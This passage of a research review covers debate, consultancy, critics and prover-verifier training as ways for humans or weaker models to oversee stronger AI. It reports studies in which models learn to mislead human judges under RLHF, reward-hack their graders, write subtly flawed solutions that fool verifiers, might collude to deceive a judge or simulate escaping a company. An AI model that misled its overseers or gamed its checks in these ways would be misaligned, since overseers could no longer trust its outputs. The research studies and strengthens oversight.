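which can beat both of them separately, although the person hasn't examined any of the model's reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything that the person knows. The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because they may simply have talked for longer about harder questions. Nor does the explanation work for the experiment's other task, questions about long stories that participants didn't have time to read. There, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy.

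In a first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. The participants could question GPT-3.5, which by design had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, so neither group beat the model's own score of 75 per cent.

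Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model initially got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't need to catch the error. In 40, the participant had drawn contradictions or useful facts out of the model. By this count, people overcame a wrong answer through their own questioning about one time in five.

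The main trial gave participants much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each, in similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched it online for about 20 minutes per question, or some 1,700 hours in total, without using other AI systems. Half of them also received a list of things to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

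The freelancers with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Neither group's research did better than accepting every GPT-4 answer, which would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right, and it rose again after they did research meant to test the answer. Their notes suggest this was because they often took it as confirmation when they found nothing that specifically contradicted the answer. One participant, who could not reach a conclusion about a legal question, wrote "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

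Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if it existed. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39 per cent of its suggested lines of research were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues did not test a rival that could point out the fault, and they say their results have little bearing on stronger methods such as multi-turn debates.

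### Persuasion by a single speaker

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of AI that tries to persuade people, which GPT-4 did not do in that trial. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

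| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

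Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The study measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth, because policy questions have no established correct answers to check against. It therefore can't show whether a false claim is as easy to argue for as a true one. It is most relevant to consultancy, where the judge also hears only one side. If a single system can move people this far, their agreement with it is weak evidence that it is right.

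None of the participants heard a reply from the other side, so the consequences for debate are less clear. Two copies of the same model would both have the advantage in volume, and it might cancel out. But two systems that each produce 300 words at a time could also make more claims than the judge has time to check. A person arguing against an AI system would be at a serious disadvantage without limits on length and speed. The 100-word turns in the 2026 debate trial would remove much of that disadvantage, though they would also make longer arguments harder to present.

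### Why the trials are hard to compare

The trials differ in whether the judge could see the evidence, who chose the positions, and whether the judge could look things up. The table shows these features alongside the results.

| Trial | Evidence | Positions | Research by the judge | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Hidden story, certified quotations | Assigned | None | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
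| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, quotations | Assigned | None | Debate 88%, no debate 60% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | The AI systems had sources to cite | Assigned | No research stage | Debate 70%, consultancy 60% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | No hidden text | Assigned | No research stage | Debate 58%, consultancy 49% |
| Recchia and colleagues, main trial | No hidden text | The model gave its own answer | About 20 minutes online | With guidance 73%, without 74%, model alone 75% |

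Judges did best when the decisive evidence was a quotable passage. But the questions, debaters and judges also differed, so this doesn't prove that the quotations caused the difference. The trial in the last row didn't include a debate, so it can't show that debate fails when models choose their own answers or judges do their own research.

Assigning positions makes an experiment easier to interpret, since a judge who always believes a consultant whose position was assigned at random will be right only half the time. It may also make debate look better than it is, because half of the debaters have to argue for something they may not believe, and a model trained to be truthful may do this badly. A mistaken or deceptive system might defend a falsehood more effectively. If two copies of one model chose their own positions, they would often choose the same answer, and neither would argue for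 the alternative. In the 2026 trial, the researchers required each debater to argue consistently for one position, because otherwise the two might have drifted towards the same one.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method of oversight with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Beating it gets harder as models improve. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, judges who hear a debate over every answer must be right more than 95 per cent of the time to do better than accepting every answer. The threshold is lower when debates are held only after someone objects, because a model is probably wrong more often on disputed answers. To measure the benefit of such debates, researchers would need to collect real objections and compare the judges' accuracy with the model's on the disputed questions alone.

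## Experiments with weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 language model decisions, which are much cheaper to collect. In experiments with model judges, a smaller or older model acts as the judge and a stronger one as the prover. Researchers hope the gap between the two models resembles the gap between a person and a future AI system.

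For that to work, the model must have roughly the same gaps in knowledge as a person and respond to arguments in roughly the same way, and neither is guaranteed. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from a debate. The human judges in that trial began with about half of the answers right, but Claude Sonnet 4 began with 85 per cent and fell to 79 per cent after reading the debates, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, and three other commercial models changed by about three points or less.

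The researchers also tried to make the judge models start out wrong by writing a false general belief about the topic into their instructions. Sonnet 4 then chose the right answer 13 per cent of the time before a debate and 8 per cent after it. The model may only have been following its instructions, rather than clinging to an opinion as a person might. When half the judges had false beliefs and half had true ones, debate left Sonnet 4's overall accuracy almost unchanged but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50 to 60 per cent. An experiment with only one of these models as judge could therefore have found either a benefit from debate or almost no effect.

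### Hiding evidence from the judge

The first experiment with a machine as judge was the digit game in OpenAI's 2018 proposal. Language models could not yet hold a debate, so the researchers gave the players an advantage over the judge in information ("knows more") instead of ability ("thinks better").

Two players who could see a handwritten digit revealed a few of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The researchers tried the game with six pixels and with four. Given four random pixels, the judge recognised 48.2 per cent of the digits. When the players chose the four pixels and committed in advance to the digits they would argue for, the honest player won on 85.2 per cent of the images. An image counted as a win only if the honest player beat all nine false digits in separate games.

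The players weren't trained. Before each move they searched through thousands of possible continuations, using the judge to score the results, so they came close to the perfect players the theorems assume. Their successful lies were mostly about the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. OpenAI thinks this was probably a side effect of the rules, which allowed players to reveal only pixels with ink in them. The best evidence against an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player had no way to show one. A debate limited to quotations would have the same problem if the truth depended on something absent from the text.

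*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. It used nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models served as judges.

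Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets. The comparison with a judge who simply answered the question alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, all text visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
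| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. Much of the benefit of debate came from giving the judge evidence, as it did for the human judges who could not see the stories.

The researchers also looked at open consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its own answer. That answer was right for 84 per cent of the visible text questions. With a single consultant, judges usually accepted the answer even when it was wrong. When a second copy of the model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

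Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 84 per cent of the time, it gives more than five right answers for each wrong one. To break even, judges must then catch more than five additional percentage points of the wrong answers for every point of right answers that a debate causes them to reject. If only half of the answers are right, as may be true of disputed answers, one additional point is enough.

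### How much a method favours the truth

A judge can also achieve high accuracy by accepting every answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on school mathematics questions. It chose the correct one more than 90 per cent of the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would have been right just as often.

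They propose to run each method twice on the same question. In the first run the stronger model argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability $p_T$. In the second it argues for a false answer, to which the judge gives a probability $p_F$. The agent score difference is

$$\log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability $p_T = 0.8$ and the lying one with probability $p_F = 0.6$, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the credulous judge it is zero, because lying works as well as telling the truth. The published scores use squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite values. Their formula simplifies to $2(p_T - p_F)$, so the scores are easy to convert back into probabilities.

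| Method | Score | $p_T - p_F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, but not by much. The judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.85 after a debate and 0.81 with no help. The test used only 100 school mathematics questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini.

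Consultancy did far worse than letting the judge read one argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth with a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. However, only the consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

### Widening the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the overseen model pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and its opponent has rating $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

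$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

so an overseer 400 points behind wins about one time in 11. Each model had one rating as overseer and another as opponent, for each of four games. In debate, the judge was the overseer. The other games were Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden culprit; finding a deliberately planted flaw in a program; and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' replies.

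Against an opponent 400 points above the overseer in general rating, the overseer's estimated success rate is 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the planted flaws and 9.4 per cent for the escape. These estimates assume that the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models, each of which checks a slightly stronger one and then becomes the next overseer. The rates fall further as the rating gap widens.

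A debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so the debate figure is not much better than the others, despite appearances. At a gap of 400 points, the judge is barely more accurate than a coin toss. The figure is also an extrapolation, since the general ratings of all the models in the study spanned only 274 points. The debates covered only 20 questions from each of four datasets.

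The trends within the tested range are more encouraging. On most of the datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at fooling a judge. Engels and colleagues expected no improvement at fooling judges because debate is adversarial, so when both debaters improve, the side defending the truth improves too. They note that this depends on the debaters opposing each other, and that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

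### When a critic helps the judge

None of these experiments explains why debate helps some judges and not others when all the evidence is visible. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give the most detailed explanation so far in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A program can check the answers to both the problems and the puzzles.

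In each debate, a strong model wrote a solution and defended it. A second copy of the same model, acting as critic, judged whether the solution was right and argued for that view, so neither side had to argue against its own judgment. A weaker model read the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

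Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c},$$

where $a$ is the number of solutions to which the judge rightly gives the label, $b$ the number to which it wrongly gives it, and $c$ the number from which it wrongly withholds it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts everything is 70 per cent accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which average 0.41. A judge who accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones is 80 per cent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76. The measure punishes a judge for agreeing with everything, which is the mistake that consultancy encourages. A gain of 14 points in macro-F1 is therefore not the same as 14 points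 of accuracy.

The last column of this table shows how often a review of the transcripts found that the judge worked something out for itself in reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, macro-F1 points | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
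| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could be due to chance. The gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern on its own. On the programming problems, the pair with the widest gap gained nothing, while the pair with the narrowest gained 14 points. The pattern also can't be explained just by models being better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true of the debater in all five pairs.

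Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that the first three pairs met and the last two did not. First, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. In the last two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, so it had nothing to contribute. Second, the judge must check the critic's objection rather than weigh or summarise it as testimony. In the last two pairs, judges did less checking of their own after seeing a critic's objection.

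*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which both conditions held. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure with one node at the top, from $n$ nodes. Each node has a subtree, consisting of itself and everything below it, and the sizes of all the subtrees had to add up to a given number $s$. The submitted program rejected a request as impossible only if $s$ was less than $n$. But the smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the top one, so the top node's subtree has size $n$ and the other $n - 1$ have size 1. Without a critic, the judge ran through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, saw that the total can't be less than 5, and rejected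 the program.

In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for $n = 0$ that it did not have. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although reading a few lines of the code would have confirmed it.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that they rejected hardly changed. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, reducing wrong acceptances is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

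Some of the 14-point gain on code came from the wording of the judge's instructions. The original instructions encouraged scepticism, which led judges to reject many correct solutions under consultancy. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether each of the two conditions matters on its own, since both held in three pairs and both failed in the other two. They describe the conditions as a hypothesis that fits these five pairs. They suggest that before relying on debate for a new kind of question, a developer could take a small sample with known answers, compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

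### Advisers who may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) deals with judges too weak to referee a debate. In its procedure, two strong models, the advisers, start with different answers to a question. In each round, both identify the point on which their disagreement depends, reconsider it, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge then answers the question. In the debates used for comparison, neither adviser could change its answer.

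The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one adviser was initially right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, rarely knew the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
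| Separate arguments from each adviser | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always following the better adviser | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

After a debate, the judges did no better than picking one of the two advisers at random. Disagreement resolution was much more accurate on average, but with the first pair of advisers it was less accurate than showing the judge each adviser's case separately. Always siding with the adviser that was right more often (Claude in one pair and Kimi in the other) would have been more accurate on average than any of the other methods.

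The judge had almost no influence on the outcome, because the advisers agreed at least 96 per cent of the time and GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, adopted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all the errors must therefore have come from cases where both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call agreement traps. With the first pair of advisers, the procedure made the weakest judges 6.3 points more accurate than debate did, but it made stronger judges about three points less accurate. The researchers think stronger judges can learn something from watching the advisers argue.

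The procedure assumes that both advisers follow their instructions and reason in good faith. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat debate as well. But judging by their own figures, a procedure based on agreement could be particularly easy to exploit. When GPT-4o held the wrong answer, it switched to the right one 87 per cent of the time, but when it held the right answer, it gave it up 86 per cent of the time. It seems to have yielded to the other adviser regardless of who was right. A dishonest adviser that never conceded would usually get GPT-4o to agree with it, and the judge would then accept the result, whereas a debate would at least keep the honest side's disagreement on record.

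### Why the results differ

Elasky and colleagues' two conditions fit the earlier Google DeepMind results quite well. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, the debaters knew nothing it didn't, and debate made it less accurate on questions about text it could see. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use what the debaters said. GPT-3.5 was in between and benefited slightly. This fit is only suggestive, because Elasky and colleagues caution that their test doesn't transfer neatly to debates in which the researchers assign the positions.

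The kind of question also matters. A failing input proves that a program is faulty, and even a weak judge can check it if it tries. Many of the questions in the disagreement-resolution study required graduate-level knowledge of physics or chemistry, and there may be no check as small and decisive for those. Mathematics questions with a known final answer had a different problem. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, including on olympiad problems from the preceding few months. A critic could then expose a real error in the reasoning without giving the judge any reason to reject the answer.

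In the successful pairs, the judges' macro-F1 after a debate was within three points of the critic's, so adopting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well as judging the debate. Similarly, following the better adviser would have worked in the other study. Neither experiment tested a critic that might be lying, which is when the judge's checking becomes essential. The critics mostly erred by missing faults and seldom invented them. Zhang and colleagues did tell a prover to deceive its judge in their simulations, but no critic opposed it.

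The studies agree that extra rounds of argument make little difference. Google DeepMind found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none from doubling the number of turns. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first statement, the verdicts in the three successful pairs stayed the same 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In theory, longer debates can settle harder questions, but a single failing input proves a program wrong and leaves nothing to rebut. The result may also hold only for models that haven't been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on a judge's verdicts. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the prover answer the critic made up for the difference.

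## Experiments that train models to give checkable reasoning

In most of the experiments with human and model judges, the debaters weren't rewarded for winning. Training on a judge's verdicts does reward winning, so it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever the judge accepted, including wrong answers. Suppose a model can't solve a certain kind of problem and writes its wrong solutions in one of two styles. The judge accepts 5 per cent of the wrong solutions in the first style and 60 per cent in the second. If the model uses the second style a tenth of the time, the judge accepts about a tenth of its wrong solutions. Training makes the second style more common, and once the model always uses it, the judge accepts 60 per cent, even though the judge has become no worse at spotting errors in either style.

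Researchers call this reward hacking. Because of it, a check can work well on a fixed model but fail on a model that developers reward for passing it.

### Grading each step

One response is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two reward models for mathematics, one trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right and one trained on human marks for each step. People marked steps as correct, incorrect or unclear, up to the first mistake. OpenAI collected 800,000 of these marks, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. It mostly chose wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, since each was sure to contain a step the model had scored wrongly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the marks about 2.6 times as useful for training.

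The step grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to get a score. Twenty steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.82, while a single step at 0.1 limits the score to at most 0.1.

To test the graders, Lightman and colleagues had a model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The solution that the step grader rated highest was right 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, with 100 solutions each, the step grader's choice was right 72.9 per cent of the time, the answer-only grader's 63.8 per cent, and the most common answer 61.3 per cent. On the competition problems, the step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions. This is a test of reward hacking, because a grader is more likely to overrate a wrong solution when it has more to choose from, but a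 mild one, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the grades.

Human marks are expensive, so later researchers looked for other sources. Some rate a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses marks from Lean to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a trained step grader only predicts whether a step is right, so a model can learn to exploit it just as it can exploit a grader of final answers. Better marks don't remove this weakness. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step graders also tend to do badly on mathematics harder than the problems they learned from, and worse than language models prompted to act as critics.

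### Trained critics

A written criticism gives a judge more information than a score, because it identifies what is wrong. In 2022 William Saunders and his colleagues at OpenAI used criticisms written by people to train language models to criticise summaries. Readers who saw the models' criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than readers who didn't. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising. The researchers also found signs that the models could detect flaws that they didn't describe in their criticisms.

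In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each bug, which gave the model examples with known faults. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's comments to a human reviewer's 63 per cent of the time.

Elasky and colleagues note that critics of this kind can also invent problems. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

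Invented faults matter most when the model under review is usually right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are correct, and a critic finds a real fault in 80 of the 100 faulty programs but invents one in 90 of the correct programs. Of its 170 objections, 90 are false, so a judge who rejected every program with an objection would reject more correct programs than faulty ones. Each objection therefore has to be specific enough for the judge to test, such as one that names an input on which the program fails.

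### Training a prover against its checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained both the model that writes solutions and the model that checks them. They first trained a model on primary-school word problems and rewarded it only for right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same question several times over, and eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

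The alternative was a game between a large prover, which writes solutions, and a small verifier, which estimates whether they are correct. The prover plays either a helpful or a misleading role. In both roles it gets the most reward when the verifier rates its solution highly, but the solution must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the misleading one. Each round trains a new verifier on an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and earlier provers, including incorrect ones that fooled earlier verifiers. The prover then trains against the new verifier.

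Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. The helpful prover became more accurate, and by the end contractors could judge its solutions as well as the original model's. It remained less accurate than the model rewarded only for right answers, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think their experiment may exaggerate the loss, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the reader.

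The misleading prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones were mostly sound with a single subtle flaw, and contractors were less accurate at judging the later ones. This result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed, but it is a problem for using the method in disputes. A person in a dispute doesn't know whether a solution is honest, and the training made dishonest solutions harder to reject as well as making honest ones easier to accept.

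The game also needs a suitable gap in ability between prover and verifier. It worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the misleading prover could easily predict its mistakes. The prover and verifier also learned from problems with known answers, which aren't available when people dispute a new result.

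### Training on approval alone

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how models behave when approval is their only reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots, teaches a chatbot to score well with a reward model. Wen and colleagues applied it to two small models with seven billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

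They then paid 35 people to judge the answers and ten computing students to judge the programs. The first group had the story and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The table compares the judges' performance before and after the models' training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
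|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments about stories | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, ratings of general chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, even though they had the story in front of them.

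Too few human ratings of programs existed to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because students in a trial run had typically written only two or three simple tests per program. After training, the model produced more programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed on other inputs. Running a program reliably shows whether it works on the input a judge tries, but when a model has been trained on a few predictable inputs, success on those inputs is poor evidence that the program works on others.

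A method that had detected deception almost perfectly in models trained to deceive did no better than chance here. The models were modest and the time limits short, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems and reviewers with more time.

Two differences explain much of the contrast with Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover. They rewarded the prover for being right as well as convincing, and they kept retraining the verifier on the solutions that had fooled it. When they kept the retraining but rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the verifiers became somewhat harder to fool. However, another pilot study, which had design flaws, found no significant change in how well people could judge the solutions.

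### A verifier and a check on the verifier

Checking final answers doesn't help train a model to write proofs, because a proof question often states its conclusion. In 2025, Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded. The verifier listed the problems it found in a proof and scored it 0, ½ or 1.

A verifier rewarded only for matching the experts' scores can receive full reward for rejecting a bad proof even if it invents the reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified its score. Adding this model's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its scores remained as accurate as before. However, the quality ratings came from the same checking model that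 the verifier was trained to satisfy, so they are not fully independent.

The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. It also had to assess its own proofs, and received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for calling a faulty proof complete. The resulting system, DeepSeekMath-V2, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

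*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* likens debate to this kind of training, in which a verifier model criticises a proof and a second model criticises the criticism. The second model helps because checking an alleged gap at a particular line is easier than searching a whole proof for gaps. But it mainly catches faults that the verifier invented. If the verifier misses a real fault, its report may contain nothing for the second model to object to.

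### Training debaters

In 2024 NYU's Alignment Research Group trained open models to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater made a single speech, and training favoured the speeches that the judge, a version of GPT-4, found more convincing. The group compared 16 debaters and found that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

Competition between the debaters didn't seem to be the cause, though. The judge was just as accurate when it read side-by-side speeches from two models trained to argue without an opponent. Each debater gave only one speech and never answered the other, so the two setups differed only in how the models were trained. Training the judge made a clearer difference. Its accuracy rose from 69 to 74 per cent, and its Brier score improved from 0.29 (worse than always answering 50 per cent) to 0.17.

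In 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test that hid nothing from the judge. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition mathematics problems, and a copy of it criticised the solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and voted eight times on each solution. If six votes were favourable, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded right answers directly.

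| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stays level |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Stays level |

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Adding a critic kept the judge a good guide to correctness for much longer. It also raised peak accuracy by two points and held accuracy steady after the peak. The steadiness matters more, because developers without known answers can't tell when the peak has passed.

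Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts $a$ right and $b$ wrong solutions, and rejects $c$ right and $d$ wrong ones, the coefficient is

$$\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)(d+b)(d+c)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 63 of these and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is 78 per cent accurate and has a coefficient of 0.44. If the solver then learns to persuade the judge, so that it accepts 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the judge's accuracy drops only to 71 per cent, but its coefficient falls to 0.15 because its acceptance is now very weak evidence that a solution is right.

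Part of the benefit of debate may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A model that changes more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The experiment in which the solver could reply to the critic is less open to this objection, since it compared two forms of debate. With a weakened judge, allowing the reply kept the verdicts accurate for longer.

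Two methods without a critic did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one. In the other, the solver wrote its work in short numbered steps for the judge to check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower with the numbered steps and then fell faster. The judge in this test had no special training in grading steps, so the result doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues, but it suggests that small steps alone won't keep a judge accurate.

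### What the critic learned

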